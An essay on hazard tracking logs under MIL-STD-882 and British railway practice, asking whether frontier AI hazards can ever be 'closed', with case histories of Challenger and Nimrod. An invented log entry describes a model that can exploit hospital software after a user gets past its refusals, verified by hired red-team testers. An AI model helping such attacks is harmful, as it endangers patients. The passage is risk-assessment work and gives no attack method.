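# Hazard Tracking Logs and Whether Frontier AI Hazards Can Be Closed

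## What a hazard tracking log records

In a hazard tracking log, engineers record each way a system could cause harm, what they did about it, how they checked the remedy, and who accepted the remaining risk. They commonly call an entry "closed" when it needs no further work. It is unclear whether anyone can close a hazard of the most capable AI systems, because developers cannot test their safeguards exhaustively and people keep discovering new capabilities after release.

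The log is used in system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a system from its first design to its disposal. The main American military standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety*. A contract can require the company building a weapon, a vehicle or a piece of software to follow it. The standard was first issued in 1969, and the current version is the 2012 edition as amended by Change 1 of September 2023.

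The provisions described below still apply, since the log's fields are not among the changes that Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists for Change 1. Those changes are a new definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian harm among the requirements that a program may have to meet, a reference to a whole series of acquisition instructions instead of a single one, and some rewording of the general requirements. In mid-2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the standard, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still marked Change 1 as the most current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

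### Hazards, mishaps and risk

The standard defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that ends in death, injury, occupational illness, property loss or environmental damage. A mishap is the harmful event itself, and by definition its harm is unintentional. A causal factor is the mechanism that triggers the hazard. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the log, Thacker (2012) recommends writing all three into every entry as source, mechanism and outcome. One of the briefing's examples is damage to a ship (outcome) from collision with a foreign object (mechanism) due to degraded vision (source).

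A mitigation measure is an action that eliminates the hazard or, where that is impossible, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. Risk combines the mishap's severity and probability.

Severity has four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal starts at one lost working day or a $100,000 loss, and anything smaller is Negligible. Probability runs from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), with a further level, F, for hazards that are no longer present. Occasional means likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, and Remote means unlikely but possible. Improbable generally means less than one in a million.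 Under the standard, measured rates are preferable where they exist, and these verbal definitions are used where they do not.

The severity categories are numbered from 1 for Catastrophic to 4 for Negligible. A severity category and a probability level together make a code such as 1A or 3C, and a matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels.

| Risk level | Codes that fall in it |
|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B |
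| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E |

No code that starts with 1 is rated Low, so a hazard that could kill someone carries at least Medium risk for as long as it exists, however good the mitigations.

The work itself has eight elements, which usually run in this order, with repeats where necessary:

1. Document the approach, including how the program will track hazards and who may accept risk.
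2. Identify the hazards through a systematic analysis of the hardware, the software, the people and the intended use.
3. Assess the severity and probability of each possible mishap.
4. Identify possible mitigations and estimate how far each would lower the risk.
5. Select mitigations and put them in place.
6. Verify that they are in place and validate that they work.
7. Have the proper authority accept the risk, before it exposes any people, equipment or environment.
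8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life, as users, software and missions change.

### The fields of the log

The standard requires a "closed-loop" hazard tracking system, in which engineers follow each hazard from discovery to a recorded outcome. Each entry has eight mandatory fields: the hazard, the associated mishaps, the risk assessments, the mitigations identified, the mitigations selected, the hazard's status, the verification of risk reductions, and the risk acceptances. Identified and selected mitigations have separate fields so that later readers can see which ones the engineers rejected.

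A contract can add Task 106, an optional part of the standard with a longer list of fields, three of which matter most. *Applicability* ties the entry to particular hardware designs or software releases. The *record of risk acceptance* gives the title and organization of whoever accepted the risk, the date, and where the signed document is kept. The *hazard management log* is a history of every change to the entry over the life of the system. *Hazard status* is mandatory even without Task 106, but neither the definitions nor Task 106 specifies which values it can take.

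Both the contractor and the government have access to the log, and the government keeps rights in the data. According to Hales, when the Pentagon's working group considered 31 civilian standards as possible replacements, it made hazard-tracking criteria one of ten essential requirements. Only one candidate, published by SAE International, was worth a full evaluation, and the group rejected it partly because its hazard-tracking criteria were insufficient.

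In an invented example, a company is building a military drone with a lithium-ion battery pack. In Thacker's form, the entry describes the death of a ground crew member (mishap) in a fire that starts when a faulty charger overcharges a cell (causal factor) in a pack of flammable cells (hazard). The severity is Catastrophic. Nothing in the first design prevents an overcharge, and the engineers think a fatal fire is likely sometime in the life of a drone, so they rate the probability Occasional. The initial risk is 1C, or High. That assessment stays in the log unchanged as a baseline.

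The engineers then look for mitigations, starting with the kind the standard ranks as most effective, a design that eliminates the hazard. A battery that cannot burn would do this, but every such battery is too heavy for the drone, so the engineers log this option as identified but not selected. They select a circuit that cuts the charging current and, for the production model, a pack with fireproof walls between the cells. The standard ranks signs, procedures, training and protective equipment lowest, and advises against relying on them alone for a hazard this severe.

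Six drones with the new circuit are soon ready for a test flight. An inspector confirms that each one has the circuit (verification), and technicians overcharge spare packs on purpose to see whether it trips (validation). The crew will charge the drones outdoors and stand well back. On that footing the engineers rate a fatal fire as Remote, which gives 1D, or Serious. This is the event risk, and it holds for those six drones, in that configuration, on that occasion. The target risk is 1E, or Medium, the level the program manager plans to reach with the fireproof pack. The matrix offers nothing lower for a battery that can still burn and kill. (The standard has no separate name for the risk left after mitigation, having dropped the older term "residual risk".)

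Someone must now sign to accept the risk, and the standard leaves the choice of who signs to the department's acquisition instructions. Under those instructions, the acquisition executive of the military service accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users, equal in rank to the signer, must agree first. In a test, that representative comes from the command responsible for the people on the airfield.

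The signature covers only the test flight. Delivery to the troops is a new event that needs its own risk assessment and acceptance. If the fireproof pack is late, the drone goes to the field at a risk level of 1D, a program executive officer has to sign again, and anyone who reads the log can see that the program missed its target.

### An AI system in the log

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A safeguard is a mitigation applied to an AI system, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who has access. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the risks it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place.

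Some AI hazards go into the log without trouble. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records while tidying up its files, that is unintentional damage to property, and every field applies. An entry for a model that is good at finding flaws in software is harder. It might look like this (the details are again invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model can find and exploit unpatched flaws in hospital software |
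| Causal factor | A user gets past the model's refusals |
| Mishap | An attack shuts down a hospital network and patients die |
| Applicability | Model version 4.1 with filter version 7, in the chat product and the programming interface |
| System mode | With and without tools that run code |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic; probability unknown |
| Mitigations selected | Refusal training; filters on requests and answers; identity checks for security professionals |
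| Verification | Four weeks of attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards |
| Hazard status | Open |
| Risk acceptance | Title, organization and date for whoever approved the release |

Most of this entry is useful. The applicability field is probably even more useful here than it is for the drone, because a new filter or tool creates a new configuration while the product's name stays the same. But the entry conflicts with the standard's own definitions, because a mishap must be unintentional and an attack on a hospital is deliberate. The prescribed search for hazards might also miss this one, because it starts from the system's intended use. Change 1 added one kind of harm that can result from deliberate acts, the harm that military operations do to civilians, but it defined that harm separately and didn't change the definition of a mishap.

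One can argue that deliberate misuse belongs in a developer's hazard log because the developer, whose log it is, did not intend the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, offers a better reason. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to stop hostile surroundings from harming the system. A model that helps to attack a hospital endangers its surroundings, so the case belongs to safety even though an attacker is involved, and Khlaaf holds that a threat can count as a type of hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, takes its vocabulary from an international guide that defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. The paper treats a model's ability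 to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a hazardous event like any other.

The wording is easy enough to fix, but the probability is harder to estimate. Unlike a faulty charger, attackers look for the weakest target and come back with different methods, so the rate of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. A newly released model also has no past rate to use.

The standard partly acknowledges this difficulty for software in general, stating that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It instead grades software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment, from autonomous down to no safety impact, and combines that grade with severity to set how much analysis and testing the program must do. Autonomous software that could cause a Catastrophic mishap needs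 analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. If the program skips any of this, the log records the software's contribution as a High risk, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The substitute helps less with a frontier model. The same model can give advice in one product and act as an autonomous controller in another, so it has no single grade. Reading the code is also a weak check on a system that learned its behavior from data. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

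The severity scale has a simpler fault. Its top category, Catastrophic, covers both one death and ten thousand. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from the AI literature in which catastrophic harm starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times the standard's $10 million threshold. A log that used the matrix as printed would put the hospital attack and an engineered pandemic in the same severity category. The standard permits tailored scales, with formal approval.

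### How far AI developers have got

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI tailored hazard analysis to Codex, an early model trained to write computer code. Drone engineers know roughly how batteries fail, but the failure modes of a language model were poorly understood. The team's main departure from ordinary practice was therefore to measure what the model could do first, and use the results to inform the list of hazards. They gave Codex programming tasks of rising difficulty, graded by qualities borrowed from formal specifications, such as how many related variables the program had to keep consistent. Codex coped with two or three such variables and struggled with four or more. It failed at tasks in which several processes had to run at once and stay coordinated. A single word in the request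 often determined whether the code was correct. Models have long since passed those limits, but the approach of measuring capabilities before listing hazards still applies.

The hazard analysis that followed assumed a product that let outside users call on Codex. It kept severity and probability and added distribution, for harms that would fall mainly on one group of people. It also changed the severity categories. In the version Khlaaf later printed, which combines the Codex work with the military standard, Critical includes incitement, manipulation, radicalization and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm, along with serious errors that affect many people. Since manipulation and incitement are not normally accidental, the adapted scale already covered more than the "unintentional" harm in the standard.

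Khlaaf also later criticized the 2022 framework, because the sources of hazard it named, such as "application" or "system design", were too general to lead anyone to particular hazards, and because it left unclear how to repeat the exercise across the many uses of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf proposes a method from self-driving cars, in which assessors first describe the conditions under which the system should work properly, then look for hazards under those conditions, one application at a time. This means giving up on assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf accepts this limit, pointing out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

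The resulting template has a row for each hazard. One sample row concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is its use on darker skin, the effect is a missed cancer, and the rating is 2B, which is High in the military matrix. The last columns hold recommended mitigations and a second rating after mitigation. The template has no column for status, verification, model version or the name of whoever accepted the risk. Khlaaf designed it for assessing risk, so this is not a serious fault, but it covers only about the first half of what a hazard tracking log has to record.

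Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about hazard logs, which they describe as management tools for tracking which hazards still need mitigation. They consider frontier AI developers "already well-placed" to keep these logs. Developers run evaluations, write publicly about safety concerns, and publish system cards that describe potential risks and the steps taken against them.

This claim is convincing as far as raw material goes. The invented hospital entry above could take its hazard, its mitigations and most of its verification field from the kind of testing that a system card reports. The remaining fields are harder to fill from a system card. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this when they call the acceptance of leftover risk "implicit" in developers' safety documents and system cards, since Task 106 requires a title, an organization, a date and a signed document. A system card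 also describes one release at one moment, whereas a log follows one hazard through every release. To find out whether the next model still has a weakness that one card reported, a reader must compare the two cards, and the second may not mention it.

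## What it means to close a hazard

A log that tracks a hazard through every release needs a way to show that work on the hazard is finished. Engineers usually mark the entry "closed", but they use that word for at least four situations.

| "Closed" can mean | What has happened | Can the mishap still occur? | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | The hazard is gone from the system | No | A change that brings the hazard back |
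| Verified | Engineers have confirmed that the mitigations are in place and work | Yes, but it is less likely or less severe | A change to the system, or a fault that the tests missed |
| Accepted | A named authority has agreed to expose people to the remaining risk | Yes | A new event, a new configuration or new information about the risk |
| Set aside | The entry is a duplicate, belongs to someone else, is out of scope or is not credible | Often, yes | Nobody else takes the hazard up, or the reason for setting it aside is wrong |

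Elimination is the strictest of these. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to level F. In the drone example, only the battery that cannot burn would qualify.

Under the other meanings of "closed", the hazard usually still exists. Verification is a finding about the mitigations, and acceptance is a decision about the risk. An engineer can also set an entry aside without changing the system.

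### Cases in which the meanings conflict

Suppose a program executive officer accepts the risk of the drone's test flight on Monday, and the technicians plan to overcharge the spare battery packs on Thursday. The officer has accepted the risk, but nobody has verified the mitigation. If a signature is enough to close the entry, Thursday's test drops off the list of open work, and the status will stay the same even if someone cancels the test to save time. The signature is also worth less than it appears, because the officer relied on a rating of Remote that assumed the charging circuit works. (The records of the space shuttle Challenger and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft show what can follow when people sign off hazards too early.)

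The opposite can also happen. The technicians overcharge the packs and the circuit trips every time, but nobody signs. The engineers have finished their work and might reasonably call the entry closed. But the ground crew is working next to a battery that could kill them, and no one with the authority to accept that risk has done so.

A later design change can also make an entry out of date. Suppose the company has both the test report and the signature on file, and a year later its purchasing department switches to a cheaper circuit board that has no cut-off. The documents in the entry still accurately describe the old drone, but the company no longer builds it. Anyone who checked the applicability field would see the mismatch. A contract can also impose Task 304 of the current edition, which requires the contractor to review every proposed engineering change for its effect on known hazards.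 A design change can just as easily bring back an eliminated hazard, since a company that switched to a battery that cannot burn can switch back.

Now suppose the charger comes from another company, and the drone maker transfers the fire hazard to that company. The drone maker closes its own entry, but a fire is as likely as before. If the charger company never opens an entry, nobody is tracking the hazard.

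When engineers set aside an entry as "not credible", they rely on a factual claim that may be false. In the hospital example, the developer might close the entry in January because it believes its model cannot find flaws in hospital software. If a user shows in March that the model can find them, the hazard already existed when the developer closed the entry.

A log can avoid much of this confusion by recording verification and acceptance in separate fields, as the current standard requires. The status field can then show what work remains.

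### The word in three editions of the military standard

Under MIL-STD-882E, the current edition, engineers do not stop tracking a hazard when someone accepts its residual risk. The common summary that they do is roughly true of the 1993 edition, but the standard has since been deliberately changed.

MIL-STD-882C, the 1993 edition of the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements*, required the contractor to keep a hazard log under Task 106, "Hazard Tracking and Risk Resolution". For each hazard, the log had to include a description, the status of the hazard and its controls, the recommended controls, the people responsible for action, and the residual risk. It had to trace each hazard from its identification until its risk fell to an acceptable level. The last required entry was the signature of the "managing activity", which meant it was "accepting the risk and thus effecting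 closure of the Hazard Log item".

In 1993, acceptance closed a hazard. Task 106 had no field for verification, which was covered by a separate task that a contract might leave out. The signature didn't have to come from the government either. The managing activity was usually the government office buying the system, but it could be a contractor that imposed safety tasks on its own suppliers.

The 1993 edition also used the term "residual risk" unusually, to cover significant hazards with incomplete controls, no plans for controls, or no known controls. The contractor had to document each such risk, explain why it was not fully resolved, and notify the managing activity. The wording of Task 106 allowed a program to close a hazard that had no controls if the managing activity was willing to sign.

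The Department of Defense's next edition, MIL-STD-882D, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), required programs to track hazards, "their closures, and residual mishap risk", but did not define closure. It redefined residual risk as the risk that remains after all mitigation techniques "have been implemented or exhausted". It also listed verification as a general requirement ahead of acceptance, so a risk should have been tested before an authority accepted it.

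The 2000 edition came closest to a criterion for closure in an optional appendix, which listed several kinds of design that would need no further analysis once engineers had put the mitigations in place and verified them. For safety-critical command and control functions, one such design was a system in which a mishap would take at least three independent failures or human errors. Verification of this kind is a much more demanding standard for closure than a signature.

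MIL-STD-882E, which followed in 2012, defines neither a "closed" status nor residual risk. Rodriguez (2012) gave two reasons for dropping the definition of residual risk in the conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions*.

One was a policy change on 7 March 2007, when the department began to require risk acceptance before people, equipment or the environment were exposed to a known hazard. Residual risk did not fit this rule because it called for acceptance at only one point. If that point comes after all mitigations are finished, it is too late for a test crew that has been flying the system for months. The 2012 edition uses event risk instead.

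The other reason was that residual risk encouraged programs to "close" hazards, and they then failed to look for further ways to reduce the risk. A backup slide in Rodriguez's briefing lists dropping the idea of closing hazards as one of the main differences from earlier editions.

The policy change is a strong reason, since a definition that allows a single acceptance conflicts with a rule that requires several. The claim about how programs behaved is plausible, because managers tend to spend time and money on hazards still listed as open. But the briefing includes no figures and no named program where this happened.

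The 2000 edition was probably only partly at fault. It required programs to keep tracking hazards for the whole life of the system, and its appendix advised managers to update the residual risk as the system or its use changed. A program that stopped checking hazards after closing them was ignoring at least some of this. But the appendix was only guidance, and the main text described mitigation as a process that "culminates" when the risk becomes acceptable, which a busy program could easily take as permission to stop.

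Under the current edition, a new event calls for a new signature. The proper authority must also sign to accept the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback later show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought.

However, removing the word "closed" does not by itself make anyone look for better mitigations. Under the current edition's general requirements, programs must respond to changes and new information, but they have no set date for reviewing old hazards, so a program could go ten years without reviewing a hazard and never call it closed.

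### Organizations that still close hazards

There is also a practical reason to keep the word "closed". A large project may have thousands of entries, and if they all stay open forever, it is hard to tell which ones need work this week. British practice has kept closure and set rules for it.

*SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance on safety management, describes the log as a tracking system for "hazards, their closures, and residual risk", almost exactly the phrase that the Americans dropped ten years earlier. Under this guidance, an entry should stay open until someone has confirmed that every mitigation is complete. Until then, any argument that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is provisional. ALARP, the usual British test for safety risks, requires a project to show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the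 risk further.

ASEMS addresses the case where someone signs on Monday and the test happens on Thursday. It notes that some mitigations take a long time, such as an operating procedure written well after the design stage. Equipment should not go into use until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP, but in exceptional cases the military may need to make that declaration while mitigations are outstanding, and strict guidelines then apply. The exception allows the early declaration but doesn't mention closing the log entry early.

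The guidance also forbids deleting entries. If a hazard turns out to be irrelevant, the project closes the entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records a justification. Only the log's administrator can add, edit or close entries, and everyone else can only read them. If another project is responsible for a hazard, the log must record that someone passed the information on. ASEMS points out that the log could come up in legal proceedings, which is one reason to keep it accurate and complete.

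The Ministry of Defence uses "closed" both for hazards whose mitigations are complete and for entries that a project has set aside, so a reader has to check the justification to find out which is meant. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter page, gives better examples of what a status field might show: the record has just been opened, it is awaiting confirmation of mitigations, or the risk is ALARP. Unlike "closed", "ALARP" tells the reader what the project concluded.

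Crossrail, the project that built a new railway under central London, went further. Sutherland and James (2016), in *Engineering Safety Management Hazard Management Procedure*, set out the statuses that a hazard could have:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | A contractor has entered the hazard, and Crossrail has yet to confirm that it is valid |
| Open | Crossrail has confirmed the hazard, and the contractor is managing it |
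| Duplicated | Another entry, which a comment identifies, covers the same hazard |
| Request Resolved | The contractor believes that the work for one phase of the project is complete |
| Resolved | Crossrail's safety team agrees, for that phase only |
| Transfer Request | The contractor believes that someone else should deal with the hazard |
| Transferred | Another party has taken over the hazard |
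| Closure Request | The contractor believes that the entry is ready to close |
| Closed | The safety team has accepted the evidence for closure |

A hazard could be Resolved for design and still need work for installation, testing or commissioning. The safety team would consider closing it only after testing and commissioning had succeeded and the documents were on file. By then, the contractor needed evidence that it had carried out all the measures within its control, and another party had to have accepted responsibility for any others.

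The contractor also had to show why the remaining risk was acceptable. Sutherland and James allowed three ways to do this: following a recognized code of practice, comparing the design with a similar system that had already proved acceptably safe in use, or estimating the risk directly. A direct estimate had to be quantitative if the hazard had complex causes or could lead to several kinds of accident. Codes of practice and comparisons draw on experience with similar systems, and frontier AI developers have much less of that than railway engineers do.

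Only the safety team, which was independent of the people designing and building the railway, could close an entry. Contractors could not delete entries. When a hazard moved from one contractor to another, the new contractor had to agree, and the team opened a new entry in that contractor's name. This prevents the drone maker from handing over a hazard that the charger company never takes on.

Some hazards depended on how people would run and maintain the railway. If design could not deal with them, a review panel could move them to a separate file for the future operator or send them back to the contractor for more design work. Once the railway was running, the operators were to take over the hazard record and maintain it as part of their own safety management. In effect, "closed" meant that the builders had finished. A company that develops an AI model and runs it for customers has no such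 handover and remains responsible for the model after release, so it has less reason to treat release as the end of the work.

Crossrail's rules are the clearest example here of closure with a definite meaning. Their one apparent gap is that they have no status for a reopened hazard.

### The argument against closing AI hazards

The case that frontier AI hazards cannot be closed can be reconstructed in five steps:

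1. A hazard is closed only if engineers have eliminated it, or if they have verified its mitigations and the proper authority has accepted the remaining risk.
2. Developers cannot eliminate the hazards of a frontier model while the model is in use.
3. They cannot adequately verify the safeguards against those hazards.
4. People keep finding new capabilities after release, and these discoveries undo earlier assessments.
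5. Accepting a risk cannot make up for what nobody knows about it.

Therefore nobody can close the hazards of frontier AI.

This reconstruction does not appear in any of the standards or procedures above. Its first step can be tested against the engineering practice already described. The other steps depend on facts about AI systems and on what acceptance can achieve, and later sections cover them in order.

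The first three steps are enough to reach the conclusion on their own. In symbols, with E for eliminated, V for verified and A for accepted, the first step is:

closed → E or (V and A)

If E and V are both false, the right-hand side is false whatever the value of A, so the hazard is not closed. The last two steps address replies a developer might make. It might say that it verified its safeguards at release, but by the fourth step that result will not last. It might also say that a senior executive knowingly accepted the uncertainty, which the fifth step rules out.

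The first step conflicts with the 1993 edition, in which acceptance alone closed a hazard. The current edition also allows acceptance to cover some missing evidence. Under its software guidance, programs should treat insufficient evidence as a risk, and an authority can then decide whether to accept that risk.

But if acceptance were enough for closure, the question about AI would be trivial, because a developer could close any hazard by getting the right executive to sign, even with no safeguards in place. A "closed" status would then record who had signed but not how dangerous the model was. The definition in the first step is partly a choice, but it is reasonable and close to what Crossrail required.

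Engineers can also close a duplicate entry without eliminating, verifying or accepting anything. This isn't a counterexample to the first step if that step applies to hazards rather than entries, because the hazard is still open under another entry. The same is true of a transfer, as long as the other party has really taken the hazard on. But when engineers label a hazard "out of scope" or "not credible", nobody else is tracking it. These labels need evidence of their own because, although there was no hazard to close in that system if the label is right, a wrong label leaves a hazard open that the log doesn't show.

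The definition also lets a developer close a hazard with only a signature if it selects no mitigations, because it then has none to verify. This may be fine for a very small risk. Sutherland and James treated negligible risks as broadly acceptable as long as they stayed negligible, although contractors still had to record them. But closing a hazard this way would be absurd if the hazard were an attack that shuts down a hospital. The definition should therefore also require evidence that the remaining risk is as low as the log claims, whatever the mitigations are, as Crossrail does by requiring a justification for the remaining risk.

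The first step also leaves out time. The drone with the cheaper circuit board shows that verification and acceptance hold only for a particular configuration, and so does elimination. If "closed" means closed forever, hardly any hazard qualifies, and AI is not a special case. A drone battery can qualify if the word means closed for a stated configuration and use, on the evidence available at the time.

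This second reading makes the argument more interesting but harder to defend. If someone discovers a capability in March, the developer may need to reopen the hazard, but closing it in January was not necessarily wrong. To support the conclusion, the fourth step has to show that such discoveries are so frequent or so serious that the January assessment was never reliable. Otherwise, an approval with an expiry date and conditions for reopening might be enough.

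Finally, someone who agrees with Rodriguez could object that engineers should not close hazards at all, so it is no criticism of AI developers that they can't. This is a fair objection to the word "closed", but the comparison still holds. Whether or not anyone writes "closed" in the log, the drone company can overcharge its batteries, measure how often the circuit fails, and ask an officer to accept a risk that both of them understand fairly well. It is much less clear that an AI developer can do the same for an attack on a hospital.

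## Hazards signed off before they were controlled

People can mark a hazard "closed", or sign a document that treats it as dealt with, while it is as dangerous as before. Three well-documented accidents followed mistakes of this kind: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, and a series of overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine between 1985 and 1987. In each case, either verification or acceptance had failed.

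### The Challenger O-rings

The shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint to tests in 1977. By 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal if the primary one failed. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, and in March 1983 NASA waived its rule requiring a backup.

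Marshall's problem tracking system worked much like a hazard log. A 1980 letter made any open problem with a part this critical a "launch constraint" until engineers either had a control to stop it recurring or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight.

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, while engineers had predicted at most 0.090 inches. The gas had also damaged the secondary O-ring. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint because of the problem, then waived it for six flights in a row.

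The waivers had some engineering support. Thiokol had raised the pressure of its leak check from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi) so that a bad primary ring would show up before launch. If the primary ring failed anyway, a model predicted that the secondary would lose at most 0.075 inches, and in tests a ring had survived a loss of 0.125. But the stronger leak check blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when the check used 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. Mulloy told the commission that changes in the putty and the reuse of booster segments might also explain the rise.

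The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. The joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Marshall kept a separate record of field-joint erosion, and it listed no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion prediction was wrong for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. Mulloy replied that the old leak check had probably missed a bad seal in the nozzle, and that the field joints already had the stronger check.

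Both records were still open in December 1985, when Marshall pressed Thiokol to close old problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo listing 17 reasons to close the O-ring entries, including tests that Thiokol had not yet run. On 10 December Thiokol formally asked Marshall to close them, while admitting in the same letter that a full solution was some time away. At a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) the following May, the chairman asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem that his company was still trying to fix, and Russell replied that he had been asked to do it.

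On 23 January 1986, five days before the shuttle was lost, the staff who ran the tracking system marked both records "considered closed". They cited a letter from Thiokol and an August 1985 report containing the company's plan for improving the seals. The evidence for closure was therefore largely a description of future work, and nobody could verify a new seal that did not yet exist.

Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor project under Mulloy, testified that the closure was a clerical error. They said they had decided to keep the problem open and that Wear never gave the agreement needed to close it. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, asked which document contained this refusal. Wear admitted that he had never answered Thiokol's letter. But he had written to Thiokol on 24 December to complain that its closure record was "very poor", with 20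 problems open and only one closed in six months. Wear explained that he wanted problems solved faster, but a contractor could easily have read his complaint as a request for fewer open entries.

The error's one clear effect was that Marshall's quality staff did not remind managers of the problem at the review before the flight, as they normally did for open problems. NASA therefore had no record of a waiver for Challenger, although Mulloy testified that he still considered the constraint in force and had waived it again.

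It is much less clear that the error contributed to the accident. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Mulloy testified that he would have responded to the warning the same way even if the entry had still been open. Six earlier flights had gone ahead while the constraint was openly on record. David Acheson, a lawyer on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that formal closure had made no difference, and the evidence mostly supports that view.

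The way NASA accepted the risk was probably a more serious fault. Mulloy could both impose the constraint and lift it. NASA's rules required him to report it to the next level of management, but the commission found that the two levels above Marshall apparently didn't know it existed. They did know about the erosion. Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on it in August 1985, and the commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. NASA instead followed the briefing's recommendation to keep flying.

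### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. According to *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the government's inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to set out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

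Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct that later ignited the fuel on XV230. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them.

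The log was more accurate than the beliefs of the people relying on it. Anyone who had looked up H73 would have seen that BAE Systems had not finished assessing it. Acceptance was the condition that failed, because officials cannot knowingly accept a risk described in reports they haven't read.

The ministry's team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to a BBC report reproduced in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, participants at a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". Under the American rules, a program manager could have accepted a fatal fire with that rating without going to anyone more senior. The team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, conceded at the inquest that the assessment contained mistakes. Army Technology reported that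 he also told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

It is hard to see what could have justified rating the hazard "improbable". UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one chapter of the review, criticizes the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyze past duct failures. The fire could start only if escaped fuel and an exposed or damaged source of heat were present at about the same time. In November 2004, about three months after the meeting, a duct of the type involved ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave called a missed "wake up call".

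Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. He said the work was poor because nearly everyone involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe, since it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account of its failures, describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

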